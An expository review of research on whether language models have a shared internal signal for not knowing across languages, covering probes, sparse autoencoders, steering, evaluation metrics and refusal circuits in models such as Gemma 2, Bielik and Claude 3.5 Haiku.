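# Do language models have a language-independent internal signal for not knowing?

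## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Large language models learn to continue text from huge collections of writing, and most current ones work in dozens of languages. What they can recall depends on the language of the question. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked which country Dharan, a city in Nepal, is in. The model answered correctly in Nepali but incorrectly in English. So it had the fact, but in English it made up an answer, which is called a hallucination, when "I don't know" would have been better.

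Since about 2022, researchers have found signals inside language models that partly separate the questions a model can answer from the ones it can't. Most of that work used English. If a single signal worked in every language, a developer could find it using plentiful English data and then use it to catch hallucinations in Khmer or Yorùbá, where labelled data is scarce. If not, a safeguard that works in English may fail in other languages without anyone noticing. Hallucination also affects languages with a large online presence. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* estimated hallucination rates for long answers in 30 languages and found no correlation between a language's online presence and its hallucination rate, after correcting for answer length.

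### Hidden states, and four ways to work with them

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises that list in a series of steps, the layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. Each layer looks at the hidden states of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds its result to what was already there:

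$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + g_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the token's position, $\ell$ is the layer and $g_\ell$ is the computation that layer performs. The earliest layers mainly process the input text, and the last ones mainly produce the output text. The middle layers matter most for anything multilingual. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, review several studies that find the hidden states of different languages are most alike in these layers. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the middle layers use a space that belongs to no particular language, while others think that space relies heavily on English.

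A list of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Much of the research relies on the assumption that a property such as familiarity corresponds at least roughly to a direction, so that the more familiar a thing is, the further the hidden state lies along that direction. Researchers have four main tools for finding and testing such directions.

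The linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself alone:

$$p = \sigma(v \cdot h + b)$$

The weights $v$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If a probe does well on new questions, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against that inference in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and also against concluding from a poor probe that the information is missing.

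A difference of means needs no training at all. Take the average hidden state over a set $D^+$ of questions the model shouldn't be able to answer, and subtract the average over a set $D^-$ of questions it should:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{q \in D^+} h(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{q \in D^-} h(q)$$

The direction captures every average difference between the two groups of questions, including unintended ones. If the unanswerable questions are longer, for example, the direction also reflects length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) therefore uses matched pairs, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. Directions from 64 such pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from two separately collected sets of questions. The problem is probably worse with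 several languages, since one set may contain more translated text or more text in a particular script.

The third tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j(h)\, d_j + b$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, or feature, and $a_j(h)$ is its level of activity on that token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so most of the $a_j$ are zero. The method learns its features without labels, so it can find candidates that nobody thought to look for. But picking one of many thousands of features and naming it "unfamiliar person" does require labels, and the name is only as reliable as those labels.

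Steering adds a direction $d$ to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the property and a negative one pushes away from it. If the model's answers change in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour. None of the other tools can establish this. It may still be unclear how the model normally computes and uses the property.

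A probe can read a property accurately from a model's hidden states along a direction that has little or no effect on the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked at which decade it predicted next. A plain least-squares probe read the birth year best, with an error of 0.07, against 0.25 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. (Both errors were measured on the 8,000 prompts used to train the probes, which favours the plain one.) To test for a causal effect, they took the part of one person's hidden state that lay along a probe's direction, swapped it into another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade followed. Swapping along the plain probe's direction gave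 an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The penalised probe's direction gave 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimised for this purpose.

The explanation is in how least squares sets its weights. Along any one principal axis of the data (the perpendicular axes along which the hidden states vary independently of one another), the weight works out as

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

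where cov is the covariance between the hidden states and the target along that axis, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the hidden states along it, $\lambda$ the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. With no penalty, an axis along which the hidden states barely move gets an enormous weight from a trace of chance correlation. The probe then leans on axes the model ignores.

Most probes for "not knowing" are classifiers, and many have a penalty, so this particular failure won't fully carry over to them. But it fits a distinction that *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws between using a probe to find a boundary that separates two classes and using it to find the direction in which to move a hidden state so that the model treats it as belonging to the opposite class. The same vector need not be good for both. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements,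 Marks and Tegmark found that a difference of means was about as accurate as a trained classifier and more closely tied to what the model went on to output, which is a decent reason to prefer it for steering.

### How to score a signal

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores six questions for how likely the model is to get them wrong. The three the model gets wrong score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three it gets right score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

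Halving all six scores doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But the average score drops from 0.45 to about 0.23, while half the answers are still wrong. The halved scores are badly calibrated, where calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual rates. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by size and averages the gap between the predicted and actual rates in each bin.

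Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. When Kyriakou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on open-ended questions, they included a baseline that guessed at random, using only the model's overall accuracy. It had a calibration error of 0.04 and a chance-level AUROC of 0.50. Their probe, trained and tested in French, had a calibration error of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.82, which makes it more useful than the baseline. Calibration still matters when someone sets a threshold, such as "abstain above 0.7", and wants it to mean the same thing in Polish as in English.

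*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early work in this area, reports both measures. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". On trivia questions it hadn't seen, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated.

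With training on trivia only, the AUROC on other tasks was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for LAMBADA, a test of completing stories. On LAMBADA, almost all the predicted probabilities were low, regardless of what the model could do. Changing the language is different from changing the task, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be harmless.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model and didn't just fit a probe to it, so they showed that a model can learn to predict its own success. This is a weaker result than showing that its hidden states already contained a signal. They also checked whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general, by taking two models of the same size with different training data and looking at the questions that only one of them could answer. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the 650 questions that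 only A got right and 0.408 to the 826 that only B got right. For model B the figures were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model gave a higher average to the questions it got right, but the differences were small. The multilingual question calls for more or less the same experiment, with two languages in place of two models.

### Four things that studies label as not knowing

Papers in this area use similar words for quite different things. It helps to check whether a paper's labels come from facts about the world or from testing the model.

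An unfamiliar name is the simplest case of not knowing. Studies label a name as unknown either because nobody could know the answer or because the model gets it wrong. Itai and colleagues use invented novels and people, so nobody could know who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested the model on facts about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the names in between.

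Some questions have no valid answer. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, since OpenAI released it. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, had people write versions of such questions with true and false premises, then translated them. These labels are also based on facts about the world, so the label stays the same even if a model has no information about ChatGPT and can't detect the false premise.

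Questions that a model is likely to answer wrongly, by contrast, can only be labeled by testing the model. Kyriakou and colleagues asked the model each question in six languages and had another model judge every answer. The same question can therefore be labeled "known" in English and "unknown" in Japanese. On MKQA, a set of everyday questions in parallel translations, Llama 3.1 8B was right 38% of the time in English, 27% in French and 14% in Japanese.

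Finally, some studies use problems that cannot be solved. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, used 313 maths problems and 1,102 broken variants, in which a necessary piece of information is missing or contradicted, in English, French and Greek. The labels record whether a problem is actually solvable, and the paper uses them as a stand-in for what the model believes. That is a fairly big assumption, because a model that overlooks the missing information presumably takes the problem to be solvable, but the problem is still labelled "unsolvable". The task also tests a different skill, since checking whether a problem is complete and consistent has little to do with recalling facts.

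Labels made by testing the model are also imperfect, because lucky guesses count as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will seem to "know" the answer about 75% of the time.

The choice of label matters even more across languages than it does in English alone. A label based on facts about the world, such as whether *Starlight Reverie* exists, is the same in every language, so a probe trained on such labels can't show whether the signal follows what the model knows in each language, even if the probe works in many of them.

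### Language as a kind of wording

Is the model in the Dharan example ignorant of where Dharan is? A survey of the subject, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), has useful terms for this. It treats a piece of knowledge $k$ as a set $Q_k$ of question-and-answer pairs, all the different ways of asking for the same fact. The model $\theta$ passes on one wording if it gives the right answer a probability above some threshold $\epsilon$. Knowledge that the model lacks altogether fails on every wording:

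$$\forall (q, a) \in Q_k: \; P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$$

The survey calls this model-specific unknown knowledge. If at least one wording works but another tested wording fails, the knowledge is prompt-sensitive, meaning the model has it but the failed wording didn't bring it out. If every tested wording works, the survey counts the fact as known regardless of the prompt.

These definitions don't limit the wordings to one language, so a translation can count as another wording. On that reading, Dharan's location is prompt-sensitive knowledge, because asking in Nepali gets the right answer. It also follows that nobody can conclusively prove that a model lacks a fact altogether, since there is always another phrasing or language to try.

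The English question about Dharan shows that a language-independent signal for not knowing could mean two things. A signal for whether the fact is stored anywhere in the model should be off for this question, while a signal for whether the model is about to give a wrong answer should be on. Someone who wants the model to abstain at the right moments needs the second kind, at least until there is a reliable way to retrieve the Nepali knowledge from English. The direction should therefore stay the same across languages, but the value along it should differ whenever the model's knowledge does.

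### Three tests

The easiest test is to read the signal from the model's hidden states with a single probe, which should separate the known from the unknown in many languages. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained one probe on all three of their languages together. Xiao and colleagues ran a more convincing version, training a probe on one language and testing it on the others without retraining. Because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on pooled languages could in principle combine a separate direction for each language, whereas a probe trained only on English has to rely on something English shares with the others. Even then, the shared feature might be superficial, such as an odd-looking invented name that stays in Latin letters in every translation. Some studies first shift or rotate one language's hidden states to line up with another's, and success after that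 is evidence more for two signals of similar shape than for a single common one.

The tracking test is whether the signal's value follows what the model knows *in the language of the question*. This is hard to test because, in ordinary data, a model's knowledge in two languages overlaps a great deal. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions in English and 40 in Greek, and the 40 are all among the 50. A signal that perfectly reflects knowledge in English and ignores the language of the question would still have an AUROC of about 0.92 on the Greek questions. Yet it would be wrong on all ten questions that the model can answer in English but not in Greek, and only those ten can show whether the signal follows knowledge in the language of the question.

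The overlap is probably even greater in some areas. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a language effect, where a model knows a fact in English but gets it wrong in a language such as Yorùbá, from a knowledge effect, where it gets the fact wrong in every language. On official statistics about Nigeria, GPT-5.6 was right 28% of the time in English and 22% in Yorùbá, and Claude Opus 5 was right 28% of the time in English and 24% in Yorùbá. These two models and Grok 4.6 scored 66–79% on the matching questions about Britain and the United States. Most of the errors about Nigeria involve facts the models don't know in any of the languages, and a signal that ignored language would work fine for those facts.

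A test can also mislead in the opposite direction. If we pooled equal numbers of English and Japanese questions from the Llama results above, a "signal" that only detected Japanese would get an AUROC of about 0.66, because the model is wrong more often in Japanese. It would have no information about any particular question beyond its language. Computing scores within each language avoids this problem.

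The informative items are therefore questions that the model gets right in one language and wrong in another, and some benchmarks go looking for facts that a model is likely to hold in one language only. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, ask, for instance, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which is common knowledge on the German part of the internet and hardly appears elsewhere. Their score for a question $q$ with answer $a$, in a source language $s$ and a target language $t$, is 1 only when the model $M$ is right in both:

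$$S = \mathbb{1}\big(M(q_t) = a_t \wedge M(q_s) = a_s\big)$$

The tracking test uses only questions that the model answers correctly in language $s$ and incorrectly in language $t$. If $s$ is German and $t$ is Korean, a good signal for not knowing should be low for the German version of the question and high for the Korean version.

The remaining test is whether changing the signal changes the model's behaviour in every language. In practice, this means steering the model and counting how often it declines to answer. Itai and colleagues measure both the abstention rate, which is the share of questions calling for "I don't know" on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. Both are necessary because a direction that makes the model refuse everything would get a perfect abstention rate, even though it would control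 refusal and might have very little to do with knowledge.

A fair steering test also needs a comparison with random directions of the same strength and a check that the output is still coherent. Itai and colleagues flag any setting in which more than 10% of responses collapse, for example into endless repetition. A steering strength that leaves English output intact may still cause collapse in a language the model handles less well, such as Khmer.

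Even a clean result from adding a direction only shows that the model can respond to it. A better test of whether the model relies on the signal in ordinary use is to remove the direction and see whether the model stops saying "I don't know". This test has to be run separately in each language, because a model could easily carry the same readable signal in English and Khmer but use it to decline questions only in English, while still inventing answers in Khmer.

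## Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Some of the strongest evidence for an internal signal of not knowing comes from names. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that is active on names the model has facts about and another that is active on names it doesn't recognise. The known-name feature responds to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features work across basketball players, films, cities and songs, so they might also work across languages such as English and Polish, but that would need a separate test.

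### How the researchers chose the features

The names of 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a free database of facts. Each type had three to six kinds of fact to test, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. Gemma completed sentences about these facts. A name counted as known if Gemma got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

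They then looked at the hidden state of the last token of each name, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. For each feature $j$ in layer $\ell$, they worked out the share $f$ of known names and of unknown names on which it was active at all. The difference is the feature's separation score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$$

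A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known names scores 0.75 for unknown names. Its score for known names is the same difference with the sign reversed, or −0.75.

A feature can score well on one type of name and badly on the others. To find a general one, the researchers calculated the score separately for each type $t$, took each feature's worst score, and picked the feature whose worst score was highest:

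$$\arg\max_{\ell,j}\; \min_{t}\; s^{\text{unknown},t}_{\ell,j}$$

Under this rule, a feature that scores 0.6 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs. Features active on more than 2% of tokens in random text were also excluded, since they would not be specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The features that work for all four types are also in the middle layers, and the same is true of Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Hidden states in different languages are most alike in these layers, which is some reason to hope the features carry over to other languages, but the main experiments were in English.

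The researchers also checked whether the features respond to something simpler than recognition. They ran the models on 283 songs released after the models' training data ends. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama, against 6%, 22% and 13% for the known-name feature. That is the right pattern, but in the Gemma models the unknown-name feature missed nearly half of the songs. (Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.)

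Another possibility is that the features only detect improbable tokens, because unfamiliar names are harder to predict. On general web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only about one token in 200. For an on/off feature that rare, a correlation of 0.07 means that average token probability differs by a full standard deviation between tokens where the feature is active and tokens where it is inactive. Ferrando and colleagues report that tokens tend to be less probable where the unknown-name feature is active, but they consider the effect modest.

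### Steering with the features

The sparse autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, which had only learned to continue text. The steering tests used the chat version, which Google trained further to answer users and to decline some questions it has no information about. The researchers asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names. They added the unknown-name direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals rose to nearly 100% for every type of name. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one case it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

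To remove the direction, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights. Every matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden states lost its component along the direction $d$, here a row vector of length one:

$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this edit, which prevents every part of the model from writing along $d$, Gemma 2 2B refused far less often. So the model seems to use this direction when it declines to answer, at least in English.

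The steering was very strong, with a coefficient $\alpha$ between 400 and 550 that made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. For Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B, the unsteered model gave Berlin as his birthplace. With $\alpha$ at 200 or 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it wrote that the user must be asking about a professional soccer player of that name, and from 700 the text began to break down. In this example, a smaller $\alpha$ than the 400 to 550 used would have worked at least as well.

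The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already refused to answer most questions about unknown names, so the researchers also tested it on questions about known names, and adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse more of them. Adding the known-name direction didn't make Llama refuse less.

A direction from the base model affects refusals, even though the habit of refusing mostly comes from later training. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reuses an existing recognition mechanism. If they are right, a model could have the signal in Khmer but not the habit of declining.

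### How the unknown-name direction weakens fact retrieval

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the position where the answer begins. The researchers located these heads by activation patching. They copied single hidden states or head outputs from a run with a known name into a run with an unknown one and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

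Given the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one fetching head in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction at the end of a name reduces this attention, even when the name is famous, and adding the known-name direction increases it.

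To test whether a strong push in any direction would have the same effect, the researchers compared each direction with ten random features, at a lower strength than before. The known-name direction raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-name direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but more than only one did in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the runner-up feature lowered attention more than nine of the random features did.

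This makes the steering result slightly harder to interpret. A steered model may refuse to discuss a famous player because of the unknown-name direction itself, or because steering has weakened the attention heads that would retrieve facts about the player. Researchers at Anthropic later traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with either feature moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

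### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

The experiment labels whole names as known or unknown, although users ask about particular facts. A film counts as known if the model gets two of its facts right, even if it gets the director wrong. The feature's activity on the name can't distinguish between these facts, because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In a sentence that begins "The film *12 Angry Men* was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify the fact, so the activity there is the same whether the sentence goes on to the director or the running time.

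Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for features that predict wrong answers. They read the hidden state just before the answer, after the model had processed the whole question, and excluded questions the model refused to answer. They ranked features by t-statistic, which is the difference in average activity between right and wrong answers divided by its standard error. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, it responds to passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The questions covered both known and unknown names, so familiarity may account for part of the 0.73.

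The link to knowledge is easier to measure when names are graded by how much the model knows about them. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), Gottesman and Geva trained probes to predict, from the hidden states of a name, what share of questions about it the model would answer correctly. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across several model families. Squaring those correlations shows that the predictions explain about a third to just under half of the variation in accuracy between names, which is a lot for predictions made without seeing the question.

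*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measures the gap most clearly. It tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these four groups had 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 invented names. Brzezinka put each name into a short Polish question, "Who is …? Answer in one sentence" (or "What is …?" for cities), and read the model's activity at the last token of the question, before any answer.

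The study used no sparse autoencoder. One method was a linear probe. The others measured how concentrated the activity is among the neurons of a layer. If $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if a single neuron carries all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. The entropy $S$ instead increases as the activity spreads over more neurons. Neither measure needs labelled training data, although picking the best layer does. The table gives the better of the two measures for each model, next to the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were right.

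| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict judging | Fully correct, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it can hardly produce a reliable sentence about any of them. Some of the answers that fail strict judging hit the length limit, but the pattern remains under lenient judging, which doesn't penalize that. In a typical error, the model identifies the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credits him with a championship he never won.

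The odd spelling of invented names can't be the whole explanation, because the same measures separate famous athletes from obscure ones, all of them real, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But they also separate obscure athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, where a pure familiarity signal should score close to 0.5. So the form of the invented names probably contributes something.

Among the 42 famous athletes, none of the measures reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe scored 0.93 on the 11B model, where only nine athletes were in the wrong-answer group, but 0.58 on the 1.5B model, where the two groups were nearly equal in size. Brzezinka treats this as a mostly negative result, which seems fair with so few names.

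He also tried semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It predicted errors in the 11B model with an AUROC of 0.87, and he concludes that it works where the familiarity measures fail. The comparison is uneven, because the 0.87 covers all 126 athletes. Only 19 had fully correct answers, all of them famous. If the 84 athletes who aren't famous all count as wrong, a signal that only separated famous names from the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.89. It would rank those 84 correctly and perform at chance on the 23 famous athletes with wrong answers.

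Bielik's familiarity signal almost never leads it to refuse or hedge. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the four models refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may discourage refusals, but it doesn't prevent them. Given the same prompts, Google's newer Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

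### Features linked to errors

Two 2026 studies use sparse autoencoders to look at errors directly, without going through names. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, selected 100 features from layers 23 to 35 of Gemma 2 9B. They scored each feature by how far it pushes the output towards the wrong answer and away from the right one:

$$c_j = a_j(h)\; d_j \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

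Here $a_j(h)$ is the feature's activity, $d_j$ is its direction, and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to turn a hidden state into a score for one output token. A classifier on the 100 features had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions from its own dataset and 0.80 on TriviaQA, a separate trivia dataset. The best competing method had 0.84 and 0.79, so the classifier's advantage fell from 0.09 on its own dataset to 0.01 on TriviaQA.

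Some of the features are narrow. One is associated with answers that wrongly give the year 1993, and another with mix-ups between related figures such as Tesla and Edison. The selection method favours features like these because it selects for promoting a particular wrong token. They look more like causes of specific mistakes than a general signal for not knowing, and it isn't obvious what a Korean version of the 1993 feature would be.

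Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, studied the effects of further training on facts a model didn't already have. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on question sets with 0 to 100% unknown facts. The models' recall was worse after training on a higher share of unknown facts. Llama answered 33% of test questions correctly after long training on known facts only, and 18% after training on unknown facts only.

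They then looked in the middle layer for features whose average activity rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. Steering a single such feature raised the damaged Llama model's score from 18% to 24%. Across the three models, the version trained on known facts also got 72–87% of the recovered answers right. The facts were apparently still stored, but the damaged model could no longer retrieve them, much as the model in the Dharan example could retrieve a fact in Nepali but not in English.

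These features may also be less general than they appear. Two of the most effective features in Llama respond to places, and the largest gains were on questions about countries and capitals. Turning up a geography feature could help a model retrieve geographical facts, so these gains may be weak evidence about how the model represents ignorance.

### Does the same feature work in another language?

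None of the three sparse-autoencoder studies compares a feature across languages. The closest test uses probes and comes from a follow-up to the Bielik study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026). Brzezinka trained familiarity probes on Polish questions and applied them to English ones, and vice versa, in four Bielik and two Gemma 4 models. The names stayed exactly the same, and only the words around them changed, from "Kim jest …?" to "Who is …?"

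When tested in another language, probes that separate famous names from invented ones kept 96–101% of their within-language AUROC, but they had seen the same names in training. With new names, the Bielik probes still kept 98–100%, while the Gemma 4 probes kept 74–93%. These percentages overstate transfer because guessing already scores an AUROC of 0.5. For a probe with a within-language AUROC of 0.90, keeping 74% means scoring 0.67, and guessing would keep 56%. Transfer is therefore nearly complete in the Polish Bielik models but uneven in the more multilingual Gemma 4 family, where a shared signal would be most useful.

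Even the excellent result is limited because the name, which is the most important part of the question, never changed. An English question with a Polish name is a much easier case than a Japanese question, where the name itself looks different. Brzezinka asks for paraphrases, translated names and more languages "before any language-independence claim". The study also labels names by fame and existence, which rules out a tracking test.

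The follow-up does show that the language of training matters. It ranks 1,200 real Polish names by Wikipedia page views and checks whether the familiarity score rises with popularity. In Bielik and PLLuM, another family of models trained on a lot of Polish, the correlation is between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it is at most 0.11. Two of the PLLuM models started from general models by other companies, and extra training on Polish text raised their correlations from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. A probe can separate real names from invented ones in all four families, but in the models with less Polish training it poorly predicts how well known a Polish name is.

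Some evidence also suggests that models store the identity of a person or thing in a form shared by several languages. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that correspond to particular entities. Suppressing one erased the model's recall of that entity and left others intact. The same neurons responded to aliases, misspellings and forms of the name in other languages. Such neurons would help a familiarity signal agree across languages, but they don't themselves signal whether a name is known. Identity and familiarity signals can even disagree, since the one-letter misspelling "Michael Joordan" is enough to activate the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes steering features specific to Michael Jordan in English and Arabic, with more fragile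 results in Arabic.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They would write the names of the same players, films, cities and songs in Polish, Arabic and Japanese, label each name by quizzing Gemma 2 2B in that language, and recalculate the separation score of its unknown-name feature for each language.

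## Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" circuit and its shared multilingual features

The Gemma experiments show that a direction for unfamiliar names affects refusals, but they leave out most of the steps in between. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The study also found many features that work across English, French and Chinese, but it doesn't report testing whether the model uses one circuit for not knowing in every language.

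### Attribution graphs

Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token's hidden state separately. A single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates all the MLPs using 30 million features:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_k = \sum_{\ell \le k} D_{\ell \to k}\, a_\ell + c_k$$

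Here $a_\ell$ contains the feature activations in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{m}_k$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output in layer $k$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps most features inactive on any given token. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, which describe one hidden state, these features can contribute to the output of their own layer and every later one.

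For a particular prompt, the researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder, added error terms to make up the difference between its output and that of the MLPs, and held the attention patterns fixed. They could then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the final output. An attribution graph maps these effects, with the weak ones removed. The researchers also manually grouped features with similar meanings.

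Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

### Refusing by default

Haiku doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a model that is just continuing text. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, Haiku apologised and replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

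In the graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sport make the name of a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them directly, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further, and these name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

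When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Every "can't answer" feature is either weaker than in the Batkin prompt or inactive. So in this circuit, the model declines to answer unless the "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the refusal.

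This can go wrong when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.

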